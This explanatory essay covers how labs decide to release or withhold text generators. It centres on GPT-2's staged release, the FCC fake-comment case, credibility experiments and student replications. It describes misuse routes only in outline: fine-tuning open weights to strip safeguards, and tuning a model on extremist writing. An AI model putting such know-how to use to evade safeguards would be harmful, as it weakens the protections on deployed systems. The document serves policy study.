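# Releasing or withholding text generators over fake comments and disinformation

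## What does a lab release or withhold when it publishes a text generator?

A text generator is a program that writes text. Nearly all current ones are language models, which learn statistical patterns from a large body of writing and produce new text one small piece at a time. People use them to draft letters, complete computer code and answer questions. The same programs can write false news stories, or comments that pass as the opinions of people who never held them. Technology with both good and bad uses is called "dual use", and developers who finish such a model must decide whether to publish all of it, part of it or none of it.

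The choice of what to release became a public controversy in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 but at first released only the smallest of its four versions. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI delayed the larger versions because of the risk of fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. Similar arguments followed over Grover, which generates fake news articles, and DeepCom, which generates comments on news articles.

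### How a language model writes

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or word fragment) that might come next. After "The committee rejected the", the token "proposal" might get 30 per cent, "plan" 12 per cent and "banana" almost nothing. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product of single steps:

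P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Each factor depends on everything written so far, which lets the output keep to a topic. The procedure does not check whether a sentence is true.

The probabilities come from the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the training software adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake, over billions or trillions of examples. The largest GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion weights, and the larger of the two models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has 116.8 billion. Anyone who holds the weights, including the developer, can then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of texts to give it a style, a topic or a task. For example, a general model fine-tuned on restaurant reviews will write restaurant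 reviews.

### The parts of a release

Releasing a model can mean sharing several different things. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman, first author of the GPT-2 report and later a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, sorts them into overlapping groups: access to the model itself; material that helps outsiders analyse its risks, such as test results and details of the training data; and material that helps them replicate it, such as the technical paper and the training code.

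| Part | What it gives its holder |
|---|---|
| Paper | The method, from which a skilled team can attempt a rebuild |
| Training code | A working recipe, useless without data and computing power |
| Dataset | The texts the model learned from, for study or for training a similar model |
| Weights | The finished model, to run or alter without the developer |
| Sampling code | The short program that turns weights into text; it does nothing alone |
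| Demo | A page on which to type a prompt and read the result |
| Hosted access | Use of the model on the developer's servers, often from the user's own software |

Running a model takes the weights, the sampling code and a suitable computer. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single graphics processing unit (GPU, the type of chip that does most AI computing) with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one runs on systems with 16 gigabytes. Rebuilding a model doesn't require the weights, but it takes the method, the code, comparable data and a great deal of computing. OpenAI used 2.1 million GPU-hours to train the larger model, equivalent to running one chip for about 240 years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The weights hold the result of that training in a file, which for the larger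 gpt-oss model is about 61 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a memory stick.

Fine-tuning a model is much closer in cost to running it than to rebuilding it. It requires the weights, training software and some example texts, and researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples.

Anyone with enough money can rebuild a model if the lab publishes the paper and the code, even without the weights. If the lab publishes the weights but not the data or the training code, nobody can reproduce the model exactly, but people can misuse it without doing so. Most models called "open source" are released this second way, and "open-weight" is the more accurate name.

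### From full secrecy to full download

Solaiman arranged the options along a gradient of six levels. At the fully closed level, nobody outside the developer can use any part of the system, and outsiders may not know that it exists. DeepMind announced its language model Gopher but gave outsiders no access. The next level is gradual or staged release, which OpenAI used for GPT-2 over nine months. Hosted access lets people use the model through a web page or chat window, as with ChatGPT. Access through an application programming interface (API) lets users' own software send requests to the model, and may include fine-tuning. A downloadable model comes with its weights, but the developer keeps back components such as the training data. At the fully open level, the developer publishes everything, as the research collective EleutherAI did with its GPT-J model and the Pile, the dataset used to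 train it. More openness makes outside research and audits easier, but it also makes the system harder to control.

The six levels do not really form a single line. Staging is a timetable, and it can end at any of the other levels. Gating, which means admitting only approved applicants, is a separate choice again, since a lab can gate a chat window, an API or a download. Labs also combine the options. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe how vetted security partners tested the Chinese model GLM-5.3 in controlled settings before wider access and an API followed, with the full weights published last. (GLM's developer, Z.AI, co-wrote the framework, so this is a company's account of its own practice.)

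Who can use a model depends on more than its place on the gradient. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release from access, and divides access into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (interfaces and the skill a user needs) and utility (for example, which languages the model handles and how long its outputs can be). Anyone could download DeepSeek v3, a large Chinese open-weight model, but the recommended eight GPUs cost about $256,000, not including servers. GPT-4's weights were secret, but a person with a browser and no technical training could use it. A closed model with a good interface may therefore reach more would-be misusers than an open one that few can run.

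Cost is a weak barrier, however. Users can rent the hardware by the hour, and small models trained to imitate DeepSeek's reasoning model run on a personal computer. Someone who wants two-sentence comments probably doesn't need the largest model.

### What a lab can take back

A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can require users to identify themselves, limit how much they generate, and block them at any time. It has none of these controls over a copy that runs on someone else's machine. OpenAI wrote that determined attackers could fine-tune its open-weight models to remove the safeguards, and that it would then have no way "to revoke access". Tse and colleagues call open-weight release one-directional because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back.

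When the risks are unclear, a lab has a reason to withhold the weights at first, because it can release them later but can't recall them once they are out. This reason isn't decisive, because waiting deprives researchers and small firms of weights they would have used in the meantime.

Gating a download offers limited protection because an approved applicant can send the file to someone else. Solaiman regards the technique as unreliable but still a barrier worth having. Leaks can also cut a staged release short. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model, and the weights leaked 12 days later. Removing a model from a platform stops new downloads there but doesn't affect existing copies, and a repaired version protects only the users who choose to install it.

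A lab cannot fully reverse hosted access either. Blocking an account does not remove the text its owner has already spread, and outsiders can train a new model on a hosted model's outputs (distillation). The permanence of a download also helps researchers, because those who hold the weights can repeat an experiment on exactly the same model a year later, while a hosted model may change without notice.

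### Why fake comments and fake news are separate worries

OpenAI's 2019 report listed fake news articles and spambots for forums and social media as separate misuses, with good reason. A news article runs to hundreds of words, its names, dates and quotations have to be consistent, and a single article can do damage if enough people read it. A comment may be only one or two sentences long, which leaves little room for inconsistency, and it persuades mainly by number, because a thousand comments seem to come from a thousand people. Larger models tend to generate more coherent text, so withholding the largest version of a model should hinder fake articles more than fake comments.

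Fake comments and disinformation deceive in different ways. A fake comment misleads readers about who is speaking, even though everything it says may be true. *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, distinguishes three kinds of comments. Mass comments arrive in large volumes and are often identical, as when thousands of real people sign the same letter. Computer-generated comments have their content written by software. Falsely attributed comments carry the names of people who did not submit them. The last two don't always occur together, since a citizen can sign their own name to a comment that software wrote, and a person can write one by hand under a stolen name.

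In either form, text is only one of the things a deceptive campaign needs. It also needs accounts or identities to post under, a channel to carry the text, and an audience that notices it. Solaiman and colleagues write in their 2025 paper that AI-generated disinformation "is only as impactful as its distribution".

### Eighteen million fake comments in 2017

The largest documented case of fake comments predates GPT-2. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal net neutrality, the rules that barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites or charging companies more for faster delivery. US agencies must invite public comment on such proposals and consider the "relevant matter presented". The FCC received more than 22 million comments.

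The New York Attorney General, Letitia James, published the results of an investigation in May 2021, which found that nearly 18 million of the comments on repealing net neutrality were fake, according to the Associated Press account *New York Attorney General* (Arbel, 2021). Broadband for America, a broadband industry group, had spent $4.2 million to generate more than 8.5 million of the fakes, all supporting repeal. A 19-year-old in California had submitted more than 7.7 million opposing repeal, and the office could not trace the source of another 1.6 million that also opposed it. By these figures, slightly more of the fake comments supported net neutrality than opposed it.

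The student used automated software and made-up names. The industry group hired six marketing firms to recruit real consumers with offers such as gift cards. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reports that the firms instead attached real people's names to comments without their consent. One firm took its names from a data breach. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge of fraud". Three of the firms agreed to pay $4.4 million, and Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023) reports a further $615,000 from three others.

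HackerNoon's *More than a million pro-repeal net neutrality comments were likely faked* (2017), an analysis by Jeff Kao, traced 1.3 million comments to a single mail-merge template, a much simpler tool than a language model. Software varied the text by swapping synonyms in fixed slots. Ten slots with five alternatives each would yield almost ten million different texts. Ordinary duplicate searches miss such comments. Kao found them by grouping the submissions by meaning, which made their shared structure obvious.

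Kao also judged that fewer than 800,000 of the 22 million comments were truly unique. This is consistent with the Attorney General's count, which leaves around four million genuine comments, because genuine comments include form letters sent by real people. In a random sample of 1,000 of the unique comments, Kao found three that clearly favoured repeal.

According to internal documents quoted in the Attorney General's report, the industry campaign aimed to provide "volume and intellectual cover" for the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai. The commission did repeal the rules, but it had proposed doing so before the comments arrived, so the case is poor evidence that fake comments change decisions.

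Broadband for America paid $4.2 million for 8.5 million fake comments, or roughly 49 cents each. At the prices Solaiman and colleagues listed in early 2025, generating that many comments of 100 tokens each would cost about $900 with DeepSeek v3 and about $25,000 with GPT-4, excluding the small charge for prompts. Most of the $4.2 million must therefore have gone on something other than wording, chiefly names and the consent that was supposed to come with them, which a text generator can't supply. But a text generator could vary the wording, making the comments harder to group with the software some agencies use to find identical or nearly identical ones.

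## Why did OpenAI hold back GPT-2, and what did it learn in nine months?

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in a blog post, *Better language models and their implications*. OpenAI, then a small research lab in San Francisco, had trained the model on eight million web pages. It chose pages that users of the forum site Reddit had linked to and other users had voted up, as a rough filter for quality. The largest version was more than ten times the size of its predecessor, GPT.

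GPT-2 could continue a few opening lines for a page or more. In one sample, the opening described a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and the model added an evolutionary biologist called Jorge Pérez, from the University of La Paz. About half the samples were reasonable on subjects that came up often in the training data, such as Brexit. The model could do badly on technical subjects, and some samples described fires burning under water. Anyone who wanted a convincing article had to generate several and pick one.

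The post also described fine-tuning GPT-2 on Amazon reviews so that a user could request a review by star rating and product category. This was the closest OpenAI came in February to describing a generator of fake comments.

### What OpenAI withheld and why

OpenAI published the technical paper, the sampling code and the 124 million weights, or parameters, of the smallest version. It withheld the weights of the three larger versions, the training code and the dataset. Outsiders could study the method and a weak example of it, but they would have to rebuild the strongest version themselves to use it.

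In the post, OpenAI warned of fake news, impersonation and automated abuse, as well as spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). It argued that text generators, together with tools for faking images, audio and video, were making disinformation campaigns cheaper. It also expected benefits, including writing assistants, better chatbots and translation.

OpenAI withheld GPT-2 only partly because it feared the model itself. Nearly a year earlier, it had written in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce what it published, and it thought GPT-2 might be an early case. It called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, recalled five years later in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024) that the staff had also been thinking about all the successors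 they could build by making GPT-2 larger, because each step up in size across its four versions had clearly made the model more capable.

Withholding GPT-2 was partly a rehearsal for more dangerous models. In August 2019, Clark told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*) that the field would one day need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that a lab without any had to create its own. A rehearsal can be useful even if the model turns out to be harmless. But this rationale also makes the decision harder to fault, since almost any outcome teaches something, and part of the burden fell on researchers who had to wait for the weights.

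OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce its results. It hoped only to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. The decision should therefore be judged by how that time was used rather than by whether others reproduced the results.

### Four releases, and a plan that appeared in May

OpenAI released the rest of GPT-2 in three steps over the next nine months.

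| 2019 | Size of the released model | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper and sampling code |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | First version of the report by Solaiman and colleagues, a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report, a stronger detector |

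(OpenAI at first gave the sizes of the three smaller models as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

In February, OpenAI did not promise to release a larger model, only to "further publicly discuss this strategy in six months". It first used the term "staged release" in May, in an update to the post, though people often describe the whole process as a staged release that began in February. The update said OpenAI would release the family of models gradually, so that people could study the effects after each step, and would share the larger versions with selected partners in the meantime.

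Accounts of the change differ slightly. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI "revised its stance" in May. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis that draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, Shevlane wrote that February had looked like a "partial release" and that OpenAI clarified in May that the release was staged. In November, OpenAI said it was continuing with its "original staged release plan". Some staff may have had staging in mind from the start, which is consistent with the promise to return to the question in six months. On the public record, though, OpenAI adopted the plan in May, about three months after it released the smallest model.

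The date matters because a stage only works as a test if the developer decides beforehand which results would stop the next one. OpenAI published the factors it had weighed in May, including how easily different users could get coherent text from each model, how much human help this took, how soon others were likely to publish something similar, what uses OpenAI had seen or could infer, and the demand for beneficial uses. It judged the 355-million model riskier than the smallest one but much less risky than the full version, and it thought many groups could already train something comparable. It did not say what level of misuse, or what score in an experiment, would make it stop.

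By August OpenAI had a firmer plan to release the full model within a few months, but said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could change this. The condition was real but loose, and whether it could be met depended on what OpenAI was able to observe.

### Who might misuse GPT-2, and who OpenAI could watch

Solaiman and colleagues sorted potential attackers into three tiers by skill and resources. People in the lowest tier have few skills and little money, and may be ideologically motivated or just curious. They can still do damage. In 2016, for example, internet trolls fed offensive phrases to Microsoft's chatbot Tay until it posted offensive messages of its own. People in the middle tier can program well enough to build a malicious product, such as a tool that floods forums with spam. The highest tier consists of "advanced persistent threats",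 a computer security term for skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as state-sponsored teams.

To look for misuse, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate movements, and consulted security experts and policymakers in defence and intelligence. It found forum users talking about misusing GPT-2, but no sign that anyone had done it, and the talk had declined by the time of the May release. The people discussing misuse showed little understanding of machine learning. OpenAI saw only a few explicit plans and nobody clearly sharing malicious code. Later discussion turned to spam and phishing, where a sender needs only a tiny share of many messages to succeed. OpenAI found no code or documentation suggesting that anyone was building a tool for this.

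Solaiman and colleagues attributed the early talk to the media attention that followed the announcement. If so, the decline by May measures how quickly people lost interest in a news story, and is weak evidence about whether they could have misused the model. The decision to withhold the model was a large part of that story, so OpenAI may have created some of the interest that it later saw decline.

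Tools were also lacking for a practical reason, because it was still difficult to get GPT-2 to produce convincing messages consistently without a person checking them. Programmers had built bots that connected GPT-2 to Reddit and the chat service Discord. Malicious groups could have used these, but OpenAI thought it would be slow to turn such pieces into a working operation. It expected the danger to grow if someone offered an easy interface for producing text in bulk. It compared such an interface to an app for making deepfakes (fabricated videos of real people) and to a program that let unskilled users join attacks on websites.

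OpenAI's monitoring hardly reached the highest tier of threat, state-backed groups. Solaiman and colleagues thought these groups were the most likely to have both the resources and the motive to misuse GPT-2, but conceded that they are "notoriously difficult to monitor". OpenAI could not devote significant resources to countering them and left most of that work to governments and specialist companies. It knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, possibly for defence, research or propaganda.

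Solaiman and colleagues also expected staged release to affect mainly the low and middle tiers of attackers, since a well-funded team could build its own model. So OpenAI could not see the attackers it feared most or delay them much.

### Research under contract

OpenAI gave four universities early access to the larger models. Cornell University studied whether people believe machine-written disinformation, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon developed tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin examined how well detectors work after someone fine-tunes GPT-2 on specialised texts. Some partners received the model itself, and others received a secure interface for generating text from it.

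Partners had to accept a contract to get access to the model. Solaiman and colleagues summarised the contract's main terms for other labs to reuse. A partner could use the model only for approved internal research, and could not pass it on or use it commercially. The partner had to report progress every four weeks and send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it. It could not publish without OpenAI's written approval, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. The contract strictly limited OpenAI's liability but left the partner's unlimited.

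Some of these terms follow from the purpose, since a partner could leak the weights or describe a method of misuse in too much detail. The publication clause also let OpenAI block a study of its own decision, although only for one stated reason. There is no sign that it ever did so. The Cornell and Middlebury researchers also co-wrote OpenAI's report, so their work is better described as collaboration than as an outside audit.

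Researchers who were not partners could use only the released versions of GPT-2. Shevlane found that OpenAI relied more on its own monitoring for real-world misuse than on the research community, and that it put limiting the model's spread ahead of giving researchers access when the two conflicted. Many researchers objected because they thought they were well placed to find out what the model could do. OpenAI's position has some logic, since each additional partner adds to the risk of a leak, but four university teams can test only a few of the ways people might misuse a general-purpose text generator.

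### Would readers believe it?

Experiments by Sarah Kreps of Cornell and her colleague Miles McCain had the most direct influence on the release. In their first study, they gave GPT-2 the opening one or two paragraphs of a real New York Times article and had it write the rest. They generated 20 continuations with each of the three larger versions and selected the three or four most readable. About 66 per cent of readers found the selected texts from the 355-million-parameter model credible. For the two largest models, the figure was around 75 per cent, statistically similar to the rating of the real article. One text from the 774-million-parameter model scored higher than the original.

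In August, OpenAI had reported that 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for articles from the New York Times.

Because the researchers selected the best outputs, these percentages show what GPT-2 could do with a human editor. They are a realistic guide to a propaganda office, where an employee can discard the nonsense and post the rest, but a poor guide to automated spam, which nobody reads before it goes out. Selection also hides differences between the models. If readers see only the good articles, a model that writes one good article in ten looks as good as one that writes five.

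Kreps and McCain therefore ran a second study without human selection. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three versions, all starting from the first sentence of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray material such as advertisements. The researchers recruited 200 people per model through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, each on a scale from 1 to 4. The researchers added the three ratings and converted the total to a credibility score between 1 and 10.

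| Model | Mean credibility score | Gain over the next smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million | 6.07 | – |
| 774 million | 6.72 | 0.65 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 | 0.19 |

Each step roughly doubled the model's size, but the second doubling added less than a third as much credibility as the first. Three ratings from 1 to 4 add up to between 3 and 12, so subtracting two converts the total to a scale from 1 to 10. The last gain of 0.19 is therefore equivalent to about a fifth of a point on one of the three questions. It was not statistically significant, so chance alone could plausibly have produced it.

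This does not show that the two models were equally convincing. Kreps and McCain expected the difference to become significant with more respondents. They also compared the models' best stories, because those matter more to a propagandist than the average one. The full model received perfect ratings on all three questions from 19 of its 200 readers, and the 774-million-parameter model from 14. They took this as a sign that the largest model's best stories were better, but a gap of five people in groups of 200 could also easily be due to chance.

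In the comments, one reader rejected a story after noticing that it described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Others noticed errors but explained them away because the story as a whole seemed plausible. No respondents said they thought a machine had written the text, although several suspected fake news. Larger models improved more on accuracy than on believability or clarity, but readers cared less about accuracy.

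The study's design has limits that matter for the release decision. All the stories were about the same foreign-policy incident, and the researchers tested the models one after another instead of randomly assigning readers to models. They also tested only news stories, so the results provide little evidence about short comments.

A year after the final release, Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) published this research as a journal article, *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*. It reports three experiments, which compared machine-written stories with an original, examined the effect of readers' party loyalties, and compared the model sizes. The researchers concluded that people largely could not tell the machine's text from human writing, that partisanship affected how credible they found a story, and that reading the story did little to change their views on policy. The article discloses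 that Brundage worked at OpenAI and that a non-disclosure agreement covered the early access.

The last finding weakens the case for withholding, since people may believe an article without changing their opinions. But an experiment with a single exposure can't show what a long campaign might do. OpenAI did not include this finding among those it gave for the November 2019 release, where it treated credibility as the main measure of danger.

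### Why a small last step favoured release

In August, OpenAI wrote that it had become more cautious about releasing language models because Cornell research had found GPT-2's articles highly credible, and results for Grover were similar. In November, new scores from the Cornell research made OpenAI "more inclined to release" the full model, because its gain over the 774-million-parameter version seemed low.

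The two statements are consistent because they concern different questions. The August results were about how convincing machine-written news was in absolute terms. By November the 774-million-parameter model was permanently public, so the relevant question was how much more harm attackers could do with the full model, which is called its "marginal risk". If the full model fools hardly anyone beyond those the smaller one would fool, withholding it prevents little harm and deprives researchers and other users of its benefits.

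Staging weakens this reasoning, because a developer that compares each model only with the last one released can reach almost any level of capability by small steps, none of which looks dangerous. OpenAI also changed its point of comparison. In May it defended releasing the 355-million model partly because the full version was much riskier, and in November it defended releasing the full version by comparing it with the 774-million model. From the 355-million model to the full version, the mean score rose from 6.07 to 6.91, a gain of 0.84, which is more than four times the step OpenAI cited.

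That larger figure would have been a fairer measure of what the whole release added. It would not necessarily have justified withholding the model, since 0.84 on a ten-point scale is modest and other groups had released larger language models by then. Believable fake news stories were also only one of the dangers. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to compare the potential for misuse of two models with different strengths, especially once people could fine-tune them.

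### Fine-tuning on extremist writing

To examine this last problem, the Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 separately on writing from four ideologies: white supremacism, jihadist Islamism, Marxism-Leninism and anarchism. They then generated text from each model and measured whether the text's vocabulary and topics matched the ideology of the source material.

In most cases they did. The models quickly picked up the characteristic terms of their sources, and a program that sorted the texts by topic separated them fairly cleanly. But manifestos often include an opponent's argument in order to attack it, and the models sometimes presented that argument as the text's own position, so the text changed sides halfway through.

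The researchers had chosen extremist commentary because its requirements differ from those of fake news. A group that wants to overwhelm the discussion under a popular video needs posts that respond roughly to the topic and consistently express the group's views. The work was therefore relevant to fake comments, which the Cornell studies did not cover. It also concerned a danger that comes specifically from releasing weights.

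The study demonstrated a capability but did not test its effect. The researchers measured the texts with software and had not yet asked experts or other people whether they found them convincing. They also did not show that extremist groups, which already have many human authors and existing propaganda, wanted such a tool. An existing detector recognised only a small share of the fine-tuned texts. In November, OpenAI summarised the result under the heading that GPT-2 "can be fine-tuned for misuse" and released the full model in the same announcement.

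### The case for the final release

By then OpenAI had several reasons to release the full model. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and the full model's text seemed only slightly more credible than that of the next-largest version. Programmers were using a tool built on the smaller versions to complete lines of code, Grammarly had tested GPT-2 for correcting grammar, and others had built games, chatbots and an experimental system for answering medical questions. OpenAI expected similar benefits from the full model. It also wanted to help researchers detect GPT-2's output and to give the field an example of a completed staged release.

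In the updated report, OpenAI also argued that "security through obscurity" could no longer work, because it had already described GPT-2 and released a small version, so a motivated group could reproduce the rest. This is a good reason not to withhold a model indefinitely. But it was just as true in February, when OpenAI published the paper and the small model together, so it can't explain why November was a better time. OpenAI had new evidence by November, and the lack of visible misuse was a central part of it.

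### What the lack of visible misuse can prove

In *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019), Thilo Hagendorff, an ethicist at the University of Tübingen, doubted that OpenAI's monitoring was reliable. He pointed out that OpenAI and its partners could mostly see current plans or cases of misuse that were public. They could not see private misuse, future misuse or the work of advanced persistent threats.

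A simple calculation shows how much difference this makes. Let p be the probability, before anyone looks, that some group is misusing the model, and d the probability that monitoring would detect it if so. If the monitors find nothing, and they never raise false alarms, the probability that the group is misusing the model falls to

P(misuse | nothing found) = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose that p is 50 per cent. If the group consists of amateurs who discuss their plans on public forums, monitoring might detect them 80 per cent of the time, and finding nothing lowers the probability to about 17 per cent. If the group is a state agency that monitoring would detect only 5 per cent of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability only to about 49 per cent. These figures are invented, but with any similar ones, finding nothing is informative mainly about groups that monitoring would probably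 detect.

Hagendorff's objection is therefore strongest for the highest tier, and OpenAI had conceded much of it in November, when it wrote that it could not be aware of all threats. The monitoring deserves more credit for the lower tiers. Amateurs often do organise in the open, and OpenAI reasonably concluded that they posed a less immediate threat than it had feared. The objection is also no reason to think that secret misuse was happening.

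The evidence was weaker still for the full model. The public could not download it from OpenAI before November, so the lack of misuse up to then was evidence only about the smaller versions. The smallest had been available for nine months, the 355-million-parameter model for six, and the 774-million-parameter model, the most relevant comparison, for about three. OpenAI had said that attackers would need time to build GPT-2 into a working operation, so three months without misuse could not establish much.

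The monitoring doesn't show that the delay was the reason for so little misuse. Amateurs did not visibly misuse the versions they could download, which suggests that a lack of skill or interest, rather than the lack of a larger model, held them back. The full version might have been good enough to change their minds, but no one can tell from 2019 alone, because there was no comparable case in which OpenAI released everything at once. Well-funded groups could have trained their own model.

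Before February, nobody had measured how GPT-2's credibility rose with size or whether it could imitate an ideology. By November, there were first answers to both questions, and OpenAI and others had begun to build detectors. Researchers could have done most of this work after an immediate release, and more of them could have taken part. The advantage of doing it first was that OpenAI could still have withheld the next version if the results were bad, but this mattered only if OpenAI would have done so.

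Clark's later assessment supports the view that GPT-2 itself was not very dangerous. He wrote in 2024 that all the misuses on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly with much better systems released much later, and with less serious effects than the lab had expected. Misuse grew when simple interfaces such as ChatGPT appeared. In 2019 OpenAI had imagined what a malicious organisation as skilled as itself would do, but very few such organisations existed. It also missed what Clark thought was probably the most disruptive use so far, mass-producing low-grade content to make money.

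Clark was most critical of how little evidence lay behind the original warnings. OpenAI had studied synthetic news articles, so that part of the discussion had some factual basis, but it had run no experiment to support its warning about online impersonation. Clark shared responsibility for the decision, so he had no obvious motive to belittle it. Still, the mild outcome doesn't make the 2019 monitoring any more reliable, and OpenAI could have been right to release the model without having enough evidence to know it.

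### Three recommendations

Solaiman and colleagues ended with three recommendations for other AI developers. The first was to develop frameworks for weighing harms against benefits before publication, with contributions from people outside computer science. OpenAI had found this weighing difficult because it had many relevant factors but no agreed way to combine them, as its shifting comparisons between model sizes show. OpenAI had begun working on publication rules with the Partnership on AI, an organisation whose members include companies and research groups.

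They also called for better ways to share the work of analysing risks. OpenAI had negotiated each partnership separately and in detail, which would be impractical with dozens of labs and hundreds of researchers. They considered vetting researchers once and then giving them access to several models on the same terms, as some genetics databases do, but saw two difficulties. More partners would mean more chances of a leak or hack, and private sharing could favour well-connected institutions over researchers with little money or computing power.

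The last recommendation was for AI organisations to talk to one another before they publish. The effect of withholding a model depends on whether anyone else is about to release a similar one, and in February OpenAI did not know how close other labs were. It spoke to several groups over the following months, but these conversations touched on proprietary systems, and OpenAI often did not know whom to contact. It mostly could not find out how far others had got in rebuilding GPT-2.

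## Could holding back GPT-2 work when others could rebuild it?

OpenAI had published the method behind GPT-2, so withholding the larger versions could only slow other people down. Under the customs of AI research, Shevlane explains, researchers who publish a method can expect a citation but can't stop anyone from using it. Within about six months, students at two universities had trained models the same size as the full GPT-2. Connor Leahy, in Munich, kept his private, but Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, at Brown University, put theirs online.

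### A student in Munich changes his mind

Leahy was an undergraduate who had never worked with this type of model or with the specialised chips he used to train it. He reports in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019) that he spent about 200 hours on the project and €600–800 on preparing the data, testing the code and running experiments. The main training run was free because Google's TensorFlow Research Cloud, which lends computing power to researchers, gave him about a week on a cluster that he believed was more powerful than OpenAI's.

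Leahy announced the model on 6 June 2019 and said he would release the weights on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He had already published his code and a smaller model, which was still slightly larger than the 355-million-parameter version OpenAI released in May. A week later, after talking to researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere, he wrote in a post called *The Hacker Learns to Trust* that he would keep the weights private.

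Leahy's reasons had more to do with trust and precedent than with GPT-2 itself. He had feared that OpenAI would ignore or antagonise him, but people took his arguments seriously. He also thought that someone would eventually copy a withheld model, and he wanted researchers to be in the habit of cooperating before that happened. If one student can release a copy of a withheld model within months, the lab has less reason to withhold the next one.

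With OpenAI's help, Leahy also established that his copy was much weaker than the original. *Addendum* (Leahy, 2019) compares the two by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text that people have written. For a text of N words,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

where each P is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Lower is better. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 5 per cent would have a perplexity of 20, the same as guessing at random among 20 words.

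| Test | Type of text | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | Wikipedia articles | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | Passages whose last word depends on the wider context | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| PTB (Penn Treebank) | Newspaper articles | 36.51 | 202.29 |

On the LAMBADA test, GPT-2 typically gave the correct word a probability of about 12 per cent, and Leahy's copy gave it less than 1 per cent. In *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019), the Stanford student Eric Zelikman reported scores that work out to about 1 per cent for the best model before GPT-2 and 50 to 100 per cent for people. By that measure, Leahy's copy was roughly as good as the best model before GPT-2. Leahy thought it wrote worse text than even the smallest GPT-2, which had been public since February.

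Leahy had at least as much hardware as OpenAI, but he had to guess at settings that OpenAI had not published. He also used a different method of adjusting the weights because the original needed too much memory, and he had let his test texts mix with his training texts, which hid the problem at first. Withholding the training code therefore hindered a beginner working alone, although Leahy believed he had found the faults and could easily fix them.

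A sceptic could object that withholding a bad model sacrifices little. Leahy admitted that the discovery had made him more inclined to release it, since most of the danger was gone. He held back partly because someone might save computing power by building a better model from his weights, and partly because a release would have undermined his message. He called the decision mostly symbolic, which seems right, since it protected almost nobody directly and its value depended on others following his example.

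### Two students at Brown publish theirs

Gokaslan and Cohen released their copy in August 2019, after OpenAI had published the 774-million-parameter version. They were master's students with no experience of language modelling. *OpenGPT-2* (2019) describes how they and their colleagues adapted the code of Grover, the fake-news generator that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had announced in May. Grover's developers had trained it on a similar amount of text, so the students could reuse most of its settings. This probably spared them much of the guesswork that had spoiled Leahy's copy.

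They also rebuilt the dataset from Reddit links, the source OpenAI had used. They left out Wikipedia because many tests draw on it, and they kept only English text. They then discarded near-duplicates and documents shorter than 128 tokens. They published the result as OpenWebText, which gave everyone a substitute for the data OpenAI had withheld. They did not know whether their filters matched OpenAI's, and they tried unsuccessfully to ask GPT-2's developers.

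Gokaslan and colleagues reported that their model's perplexities were similar to GPT-2's on most tests. Its text had familiar weaknesses. For example, their sample begins by attacking recycling and ends by urging readers to join a recycling network.

They put the cost of training at about $50,000, the market price of the computing, which Google again provided through its research programme. Slower methods would have cost less.

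They argued that delaying publication protects people only if the model is hard to copy. If two beginners could copy it, so could many others, including malicious people. They also considered language models the best available tool for detecting machine-written text, so publishing the weights would help defenders.

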